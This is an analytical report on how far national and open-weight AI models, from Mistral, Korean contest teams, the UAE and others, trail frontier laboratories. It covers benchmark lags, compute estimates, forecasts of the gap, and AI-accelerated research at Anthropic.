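South Korea's science ministry announced in August that Motif 3, from the start-up Motif Technologies, had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. That put it tenth in the world and first outside the US and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). The index then became harder. In October, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that France's Mistral Large 4 was first outside the two countries, with 38 points. The index changed again on 27 October, which lowered Large 4's score to 25, according to *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (Le Fil IA, 2026).

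| Model | Country | Date of score | Score | Leader's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | South Korea | August 2026 | 47 | 63 | 16 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | France | Early October 2026 | 38 | 58 | 20 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | France | 27 October 2026 | 25 | 58 | 33 |

Motif 3's lag is easier to estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, scored 51 on a nearly identical version of the index, so the frontier had passed 47 by then, five and a half months before the ministry's announcement. An earlier model may also have passed 47, which would make the lag longer.

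Estimating Large 4's lag takes an extra step because nobody has published GPT-5.4's score on the October scale. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 12 and 14 points when the tests changed between August and September. If GPT-5.4 lost as much, its score fell from 51 to between 37 and 39, about level with Large 4's 38. Mistral launched the preview on 6 October, so the lag was about seven months. But weaker models often lose more when tests get harder, so GPT-5.4 may have fallen below Large 4, and the lag could easily be a month or two shorter. The same adjustment puts Motif 3 at 33 to 35, which fits Downing's ranking.

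Epoch AI's index gives a similar but very uncertain lag for an older model, Mistral Medium 3, which was released on 7 May 2025 and scored 134.9. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six and a half months earlier, scored within a point of that. OpenAI's o1-mini, which led the index at the time, came out almost eight months before Medium 3. If Medium 3's score were at the low end of its interval, 124.9, it would match the original GPT-4, and the lag would be 26 months.

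If Downing's ranking is right, no Canadian, Japanese, Indian, Swiss or Emirati model that Artificial Analysis had tested scored above 38 in early October, so those countries were at least as far behind as France.

### Mistral

Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. It raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation above €21 billion, with Samsung among the investors, according to yam News' *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). A year earlier, a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML had valued it at €11.7 billion.

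Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. yam News reports that training took about two months. Each chip can perform roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 15–30% of that speed, the cluster would have performed 0.7–1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 60 days.

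DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has the same number of active parameters, took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Mistral therefore has enough compute for a training run as large as a leading Chinese developer's. But 3,800 of these chips are equivalent to fewer than 10,000 H100s, less than 1% of what Anthropic was using in December 2025. If this cluster is most of what Mistral has, the company has little compute left for experiments.

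Mistral reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning after the preview raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%. A jump that large suggests that the preview was undertrained in this skill, and that some of the lag was due to unfinished training.

Mistral published the improved model's weights on 29 October and called it the best open-weight model for coding. That claim was true only by a narrow margin and not for long:

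- On FrontierCode 2.0, Mistral gives Large 4 19.7% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 19.3%. On a test with 132 tasks, the difference is about half a task. Two days earlier, Artificial Analysis had given a newer version of the DeepSeek model 28%, although it ran the test with its own software.
- On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Large 4's 41% narrowly beat the 40% of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had already scored 67%, the highest of any model, and Moonshot published its weights in early November.

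The cyber results are also mixed. Mistral claims first place among open models for cyber defence as well as for coding (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). But on Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis cyber index, Large 4 scores 51%, behind open models from DeepSeek (57%) and Xiaomi (56%). The preview did get the highest score of any model, 82%, on a test that requires reproducing a real software flaw and then fixing it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task, so scores on this test depend as much on whether a model accepts the task as on its skill.

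Large 4 did better with human judges than on the index. Mistral reported that in blind comparisons of code, graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 64% of the time each, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 78% of the time. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) places the model in the middle of the pack.

Mistral's main selling point is that customers keep control of the AI they use. Nolan describes its pitch to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI, as Anthropic's customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June. Buyers can run Large 4 on their own machines or use a European service that Mistral operates under European law. Mistral says the industries it works with include finance, manufacturing, pharmaceuticals and the public sector. The American defence contractor Booz Allen has tested Large 4 for finding flaws in source code.

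Such customers may accept a weaker model, but they still pay to run it. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called running costs the preview's biggest flaw. Mistral says the final version generates 30% fewer tokens on Terminal-Bench.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea's government launched a contest in 2025 to develop models that can rival American and Chinese ones. Five teams entered, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. The government eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026 and later added Motif, which it eliminated in August. 박 (2026) reports in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* that the government will choose two winners from the remaining three teams in early 2027.

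Motif was the team closest to the frontier. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, gives the scoring of the second round:

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Average of four teams | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 9.48 | 11.9 (Motif) |
| Korean agency's benchmarks | 15 | 13.05 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | 29.5 (LG) |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 10.53 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) |
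| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | 7.6 (LG) |

Motif's 11.9 points are almost exactly a quarter of its index score, so the ministry seems to have scaled the index directly. If so, the three surviving models averaged about 35 on the index, 12 points below the model the ministry dropped. The Korean benchmarks barely separated the teams, probably because their models already scored close to the maximum.

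The vice-minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, said Motif had done somewhat worse on usability and applicability. Judging models on these criteria was defensible for a programme meant to spread AI through the economy. SK Telecom's model already had large commercial deployments, and Upstage had connected its model to the web portal Daum. But the criteria also make the contest a poor way to reach the frontier, and the winners' scores will understate what Korean developers can do.

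The government also provides little support by frontier standards. It is raising the teams' allocation from around 768 Nvidia B200 chips to about 1,000. Even if each team receives that many, it will have about a quarter as many as Mistral used for Large 4.

The teams are nevertheless building large models. SK Telecom went from a model with 519 billion parameters to one with 688 billion between rounds, according to 안 and 서 (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*. LG's co-head of research told them that small models alone could not close the gap with the global technology companies. 정 (2026) explains in *'독파모' 4강 승부처는 '효율'…모델별 전략 뜯어보니* that LG saved computing power by "upcycling", or expanding an existing model while keeping what it has learned.

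### What counts as trained from scratch

The contest's worst dispute was over whether the models were really Korean. The ministry let teams borrow published designs but required them to train the weights themselves from scratch. LG's upcycling reused older weights, but it fits the spirit of that rule because those weights were LG's own.

In January 2026, the head of Sionic AI, another Korean start-up, accused Upstage of deriving its model from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. The evidence was that some of the two models' normalisation parameters, which rescale signals between layers, were about 96% similar. Upstage opened its training records to outside inspection, and the accuser apologised.

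The statistic was weak evidence from the start. It was a cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Normalisation parameters are mostly positive numbers of similar size. For two unrelated lists with mean m and standard deviation s, the expected similarity is about:

m² / (m² + s²)

If the standard deviation is a fifth of the mean, this gives 96% for unrelated models. The same statistic is much more informative for ordinary weights, because those are scattered around zero, so unrelated models score close to zero.

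Naver Cloud acknowledged that its model processed images with a component from Alibaba's Qwen, including the component's weights. The company defended this as a sensible use of standard technology, and the language part of the model was its own. The ministry still ruled that the model failed its independence standard. After the first round, the ministry also raised the weight of independence and usability from 10 points to 15.

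Even a strict rule about weights leaves a large gap. A developer can start from random weights and still train on answers from Claude or DeepSeek, and comparing the models' weights will not reveal it.

### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirates nearly led in open-weight models early on, then fell behind. In September 2023, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips. The training took 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb, more than DeepSeek later used for V3. Falcon scored about 70% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That was roughly level with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT nine months earlier, but well below GPT-4's 86%.

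The institute's later Falcon models through 2025 had 34 billion parameters or fewer. They were useful on modest hardware but did not compete with the largest models. Falcon therefore shows that a developer can have enough money and chips for one large training run and still not stay near the frontier.

Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the Abu Dhabi company G42 released the country's next prominent model, K2 Think (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2), in September 2025. The developers started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and added fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They reported 90.8% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, 18 points higher than DeepSeek's distilled model built on the same base.

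Researchers at ETH Zurich disputed the comparison in *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think* (2025). They found that about half the problems in one of the mathematics benchmarks used to test K2 Think were also in its training data. K2 Think had also received help that its rivals had not, including a separate planning model and the selection of one answer from three. These are serious objections to the claim that a 32-billion-parameter model had matched far larger ones, but they don't show that the added training was worthless.

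The university then trained its own 70-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens, using about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. In January 2026 it used this model as the base for K2 Think V2, ending the dependence on Alibaba within five months.

Imported chips could give the Emirates a larger role. In May 2025, the Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. In November 2025, the United States authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, about nine times as many chips as Mistral used for Large 4.

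Only part of the campus counts as Emirati capability, because OpenAI is one of the main customers for its first gigawatt and the chips that serve ChatGPT will not be training Emirati models such as Falcon. The arrangement also requires American approval, so the Emirates would depend on foreign chips instead of foreign models.

### Canada, Japan, India and Switzerland

For each country, the table lists one model that its developers trained from scratch. Where the developers have published the number of training tokens, the compute figures again come from the rule of thumb.

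| Country | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Cohere's Command A (March 2025) | 111 billion | Undisclosed | MMLU: 85.5%, against 88.5% for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Japan | LLM-jp-3 172B (December 2024) | 172 billion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Above GPT-3.5 on Japanese-language tests |
| India | Sarvam 105B (February 2026) | 105 billion, 10.3 billion active | 7.4 × 10²³ | GPQA Diamond: 78.7%, against 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b |
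| Switzerland | Apertus 70B (September 2025) | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Average of six language tests: 67.5%, against 67.3% for Llama 3.1-70B |

Sarvam's result is the strongest relative to the compute it used. If the model's general ability is also close to that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scores 139.6 on Epoch's index, Sarvam was 14 months behind the frontier at release, since o1 had passed that level 14 months earlier. That assumption rests on a few developer-reported scores, so the lag is only a rough estimate.

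A lack of computing power can't fully explain these lags. Apertus took 50% more operations to train than Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out two months later and was less than seven months behind the frontier. More likely, the Swiss universities that built Apertus had different goals. They published the training data and methods as well as the weights, respected website owners' requests not to use their text, and covered more than 1,000 languages. They did not do the large-scale reinforcement learning that makes a strong reasoning model.

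Few developers are that open. The European Open Source AI Index wrote that Mistral's previous flagship, the 675-billion-parameter Large 3, helped with local control of data but set no new standard for openness.

Cohere, based in Toronto, mainly sells models that companies can run privately on few chips, so it has little reason to aim for the highest score. Its newer Command A+ starts answering after 0.41 seconds, the second-shortest wait of any model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*.

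### National models on foreign weights

K2 Think is one of several national flagship models built on another country's model. Sarvam adapted its first large release, Sarvam-M in May 2025, from Mistral Small. In Japan, the online retailer Rakuten launched a model with about 700 billion parameters in March 2026, and users soon found signs in its configuration files that it was based on DeepSeek-V3.

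A high score for such a model is weak evidence of national capability, because most of the ability may come from the base. The gain over the base is a better measure. Sarvam reported that Sarvam-M did about 20% better than its Mistral base on Indian-language tests and 21.6% better in mathematics. Those gains matter to people who speak Hindi or Tamil, and they are evidence of skill in fine-tuning and in collecting local data, but not that India could have replaced the Mistral model if it had become unavailable.

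Adapting a foreign model does not seem to stop a developer from learning to train its own. Sarvam announced its 105-billion-parameter model nine months after Sarvam-M, and the Emirati university moved to its own base model even faster. Both had to do much of the same work, such as preparing data, building tests and running reinforcement learning, whether they adapted a model or trained their own.

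### Whether to chase the frontier

The main argument for national models is control, and the temporary loss of access to Claude Fable 5 strengthened it. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts, warned in July that countries relying on foreign models may lose control over standards, safeguards and how well the models suit local needs. The panel also found that two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the* (2026). South Korea's ministry is considering another programme for frontier-level models, and Xinhua reports that President Putin called in November for more support for Russian ones.

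The main counterargument is the cost of computing power. A developer with a tenth of OpenAI's computing power could still be most of a year behind. At the end of 2025, that tenth was equivalent to about 174,000 H100s, or roughly 70,000 GB300s. G42's authorised purchases would cover half of that, and South Korea's 1,000 chips less than 2%.

The UN panel's brief of 22 November 2026 set out cheaper ways to gain AI capability than building frontier models. According to Xinhua's summary, countries can use existing systems, deploy or adapt open-weight models, or build their own models, and the right choice depends on the problem, the resources available and national priorities. The United Nations' *AI explained* adds that countries need infrastructure, expertise and institutions to deploy AI on their own terms, which is true of all these routes.

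Judged by index scores, adaptation is the better option for now. On 27 October, the two best models with published weights, both Chinese, scored 32, against 25 for the Large 4 preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were published soon after, scored 46. A government that cares mainly about capability could have downloaded that model for free, though running it takes a large cluster.

Relying on Chinese weights carries its own risk, since Alibaba has kept its newest flagship closed and Beijing has proposed export controls. But if new releases stopped, a country would keep the models it had already downloaded and fall another month behind with each month that passed. A national developer would become the better option only after its own models had surpassed the last foreign release, which would probably take Mistral some months. Most countries would therefore do better to adapt open models now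 and keep a competent training team as insurance than to pay to develop models near the frontier. Keeping a team is more worthwhile for countries that already have one, such as France and South Korea, and for uses such as defence and cybersecurity, where a model's origin can matter more than its score.

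## Forecasts of the gap and how earlier ones fared

Forecasts of the gap have been wrong in both directions, usually because forecasters assumed recent trends would continue. In early 2024 a well-informed observer thought open models were falling further behind, but Meta caught up a few months later. In June 2026 extending a straight line through past lags gave a gap of zero on 3 December 2026, but in November Anthropic still had a large lead. A lag of about five months is probably the best guess for 2027. That estimate could prove wrong because AI has begun to speed up its developers' research and Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models.

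### Falling further behind, early 2024

In an interview that took place before Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, the podcaster Shawn Wang said that closed models were well ahead of open ones and that "the gap is widening". He pointed out that no open model came close to the original GPT-4, let alone GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had announced in November 2023. The interview appears in Schneider and Hauser's *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, dated August 2024.

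Wang was right about the size of the gap at the time but wrong about how it would change. A Chinese model matched GPT-4 in May 2024, and in July Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch's index. By the interview's publication date, the gap was too small to measure.

This mistake is easy to make because a backward-looking lag grows by a month every month until the follower releases something better. Anyone who checks shortly before that release will see a widening gap.

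Wang's reason for the forecast was that large laboratories were pursuing step changes, while developers with few chips were making small improvements to known techniques. This theory correctly predicted that the next step change would come from a large laboratory, as it did when OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024. It did not predict how soon others would copy the advance, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning models by January 2025.

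The other speakers' forecasts had mixed results. Alessio Fanelli, Wang's co-host, expected open developers to do best with models of roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Jordan Schneider thought that Chinese developers short of chips might stay only "a few months or years" behind. He was correct, but the range is so wide that almost any outcome would have fit.

### A Chinese model at the top of a leaderboard

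The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investment firm Air Street Capital, makes predictions and grades them the following year. One of its 2025 predictions, summarised in Air Street Press' *the state of ai 2025* (2025), was that a Chinese laboratory would top a global leaderboard. The full wording gave Arena and Artificial Analysis as examples.

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded this forecast correct because Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's web development ranking in July, but acknowledged that Kimi K3 led on only one kind of task, not overall.

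By State of AI Report's own earlier standard, the forecast should have been graded a miss. Before the grading, its *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* said that the result had to cover broad capability and that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". In July, Kimi K3 ranked 11th overall on Arena and third on the Artificial Analysis index.

A 2024 prediction has a similar weakness. The forecasters expected an open alternative to OpenAI's o1 to beat o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks, and they judged the prediction correct based on R1's results on three tests.

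| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |

The grade fits the wording, but the software result comes down to one or two tasks out of 500, and o1 kept a three-point lead on Epoch's index. Both predictions came true on selected tests but would have failed on a broad index. Forecasts that China will "overtake" are therefore hard to score unless the forecaster names the ranking in advance and keeps to it.

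The forecasters' overall record is of little help in judging the next prediction. Since 2018 they have graded 69 predictions, on topics from video games to chip companies, as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. None of the nine new predictions is about China taking the lead.

### A gap of zero on 3 December 2026

Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, plotted how far open-weight models had trailed closed ones on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a line of best fit reached zero six months after publication. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, didn't take the date seriously.

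The forecast was almost certainly wrong. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in the October ranking, had scored 46.

Dborin's second calculation has done much better. Artificial Analysis publishes results for 18 benchmarks, and Dborin repeated the calculation on each. The average lag was just under five months and barely changed over the whole period. Most of the apparent catching up came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most other benchmarks it had grown moderately. Kimi K3 came out a few weeks later and was 4.4 months behind on Epoch's index, close to Dborin's average.

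### Why a line through a few lags misleads

The date at which such a line reaches zero depends heavily on the last model included. In yaroslavvb's figures for the same index, DeepSeek-V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024 and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind in April 2026. A line through those two points reaches zero in September 2026. GLM-5.2, released eight weeks after V4 Pro, in June, was 3.4 months behind. A line from DeepSeek-V3 to GLM-5.2 reaches zero in late March 2027, more than six months later than the first line. A year after that, the second line would put open-weight models four months ahead of the closed models they learn from.

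Epoch's index can support widely different conclusions about the gap. The table shows least-squares lines fitted to the release-day lags of the nine Chinese models that set clear national records between January 2025 and July 2026.

| Models included | Change in the lag per year | When the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | About +2 months | Never |
| Eight, without DeepSeek-R1 | About +0.5 months | Never |
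| The five from 2026 | About −4 months | Autumn 2027 |

R1 has so much influence because it came first and had an unusually short lag of five weeks. Even with all nine models, the 95% interval for the slope runs from a lag that shrinks by almost a month a year to one that grows by five months a year, and it doesn't include the uncertainty in each model's score.

A better method is to extrapolate the scores themselves, since a follower catches up only if its scores rise faster than the leader's. In July 2026, scaling01 did this and projected that Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch's index.

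Even this method gives inconsistent dates. scaling01's trend for China as a whole reaches the level of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model, while Moonshot's own trend reaches it on 23 December 2026. The dates can't both be right, because China reaches a level as soon as any Chinese company does. The forecasts are therefore uncertain by at least a couple of months, even if the trends hold. In cyber skills, all these dates may be too late, since Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as the newer Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's three tests.

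### Convergence, a constant lag or divergence

#### Convergence

The best evidence for convergence is progress in coding and agent tasks. scaling01 found that the main Chinese developers had improved faster than the American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some time between August and October 2025, despite having less computing power. scaling01 suggests copying and distillation as possible explanations, though these can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it. The other possible explanations are heavy training for the skills the index measures and luck in the choice of companies, since the comparison picks out the two that improved fastest.

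The October rebuild of the index showed how much the measured gap depended on the tests used. The evidence that second-tier developers are catching up is therefore strong for coding but not for overall capability.

If no Chinese model has led the Artificial Analysis index by the end of 2027, scaling01's forecast that Chinese models would take the lead late that year will have been wrong. The weaker claim that the lag is shrinking will look doubtful if the Chinese models that set clear records on Epoch's index in 2027 are still about five months behind on average.

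#### A roughly constant lag

In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI thought the capability gap between the United States and China was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and China's limited chip production. Ho guessed, with low confidence, that the gap had stayed similar because the ratio between the two countries' total computing power hadn't changed much.

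Ho was much less certain about the longer run. Chinese developers could smuggle or rent more chips, domestic production could catch up, and the latest Five-Year Plan contains signs of a stronger push towards artificial general intelligence. Ho also allowed that the gap could widen, so the forecast is only partly one of a constant lag.

The nine lags on Epoch's index average 4.9 months and typically differ from that by about two months. If Chinese developers set five more clear records in 2027, their average lag could fall anywhere between about 2.5 and 7.3 months by chance alone. An average outside that range would count against a constant lag, and one below it would also count against Ho's forecast, but an average of four or six months would be little help in judging either.

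#### Divergence

According to Epoch AI, Tang Jie of Zhipu, now Z.ai, said in early 2026 that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". The claim deserves some weight because a developer has little commercial reason to say its rivals are pulling away. But it could help Tang argue for more chips or state support, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did well a few months later.

Ho considers a wider gap plausible in the near term. American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and will hold millions of chips. The analysis of 17 benchmarks described earlier also found that open-weight models had been falling further behind since R1.

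The gap with Anthropic may matter more than the gap with the United States as a whole. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's score on Epoch's index was rising by 18 points a year, or 25 if one counts Mythos Preview, though the higher figure depends on that single model. The estimates were 16 points for Z.ai and about 14 each for OpenAI and Moonshot. At those rates, Chinese developers could keep pace with OpenAI while both fell behind Anthropic.

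The forecast of divergence would look wrong if Chinese records in 2027 were on average no more than five months behind those of the leading laboratories, unless those laboratories had also started holding their models back for longer.

### AI that speeds up its makers' research

Before anyone else has access to its best models, a leading laboratory can use them to build the next ones. Ho expected this to widen the gap within a few years, even if the ratio of computing power stayed fixed. In September, Anthropic's chief executive cited much faster AI progress since about the summer as a reason to slow down (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

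METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. METR's staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025.

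Outsiders can't check much of this. METR was able to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. If that is the real reason, Anthropic thinks its rivals could copy at least some of what it has learned.

The 80% is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of progress in AI software:

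progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour includes work by AI, and compute means the computing power a developer has for research and development. To double progress, a company would need either 3.5 times as much labour or twice as much of both labour and compute. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Counting that compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but most research compute goes to experiments.

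Who is right matters little for second-tier developers. AI systems that do research need chips to run, as do their experiments, and Chinese developers are short of chips.

The effect on the lag depends on whether followers speed up too. Suppose a leader and a follower are five points apart on Epoch's index, as Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 were, and both have been gaining 14 points a year. The table shows where they would stand a year after one or both began to improve 1.9 times as fast.

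| Who speeds up | Gap in points | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 4.3 months | 4.3 months |
| Both | 5 | 2.3 months | 2.3 months |
| Only the leader | 17.6 | 7.9 months | 15.1 months |

In the last case, the usual measure of the lag rises by less than four months, while the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level more than triples. If both speed up, the lag halves even though neither has gained on the other. A lag of two or three months in 2027 would therefore prove convergence only if the gap in points had also shrunk.

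Published scores don't yet show the leaders pulling away. If the frontier had sped up to 1.9 times its earlier pace in October 2025 and Chinese developers hadn't sped up at all, Kimi K3 would have been about 14 points behind by July 2026 instead of five. One reason is that the frontier as a whole accelerated less than Anthropic did. Between December 2025 and April 2026, the frontier rose at about 18 points a year, 1.3 times its earlier pace. Followers also benefit from AI assistance. At Moonshot, for example, an early version of Kimi K3 did most of the kernel optimisation.

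AI's effect on the pace of AI research could still grow. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers at Anthropic described early signs of this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

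The State of AI Report predicts that by its next edition, due in 2027, an autonomous AI team that sets its own agenda will beat human-led model research given equal time and computing power. If this happens first at a leading laboratory, the gap between the leaders and second-tier developers becomes much more likely to widen.

### Models that stay private

All the lags above are measured from public releases. That matters more now that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

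Pausing releases can shrink the measured lag without shrinking the real one, but delaying training slows Anthropic itself, which gives followers time to catch up.

Second-tier developers probably don't gain much from Anthropic's six-week training delay. Six weeks would be almost a third of Kimi K3's lag if Anthropic's progress stopped completely, but its other research continues, and the delay doesn't bind OpenAI or Google. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, shows the delay postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. A commenter on LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages anyway. Anthropic could extend the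 delay if security and safety haven't improved enough by January (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Restricting how a laboratory uses its own models would matter more. The AI Futures Project also modelled a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help with capabilities research, and estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period, which would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress.

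How long the leading laboratories can wait depends on their Chinese rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei calling the six-week pause "very substantial" because American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". His figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate of the usual lead, so it fits the measured lags of four to eight months.

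The AI Futures Project also treats Chinese developers as close followers. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. The group therefore wants an immediate pause followed by negotiations with China. If the negotiations failed, it would want American developers to go as slowly as they could without losing to China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The two sides disagree much more about how long safety research will take than about how far behind China is.

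Leading labs have kept finished models private before. According to Wang, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. Measured from that date, the longest recorded Chinese lag was 21 months rather than 14. In July 2026, scaling01 argued that Kimi K3 seemed to be catching up mostly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models, and that nobody would speak of a catch-up if Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 were public. Both were out by September, but the best open-weight model still came close to the leader on the Artificial Analysis index until the index was rebuilt in October, so the outcome supports scaling01's argument on the new tests but not on the old ones.

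Theft could also close the gap, at least briefly. The State of AI Report's forecasters predict that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model, and Anthropic gave better protection of its weights as a main reason for the training delay. But Fanelli argued in 2024 that anyone who stole GPT-4 would get a model that was already two years old and lack the chips to serve many customers. An unreleased model would be worth much more to a thief.

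Anthropic's first general release after its six-month pause will test how much private models matter. If the company has kept improving at its recent pace, the new model should score at least nine points above Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. A much smaller gain would suggest that Anthropic's private models were not far ahead of its public ones, and that lags estimated from public releases were about right.
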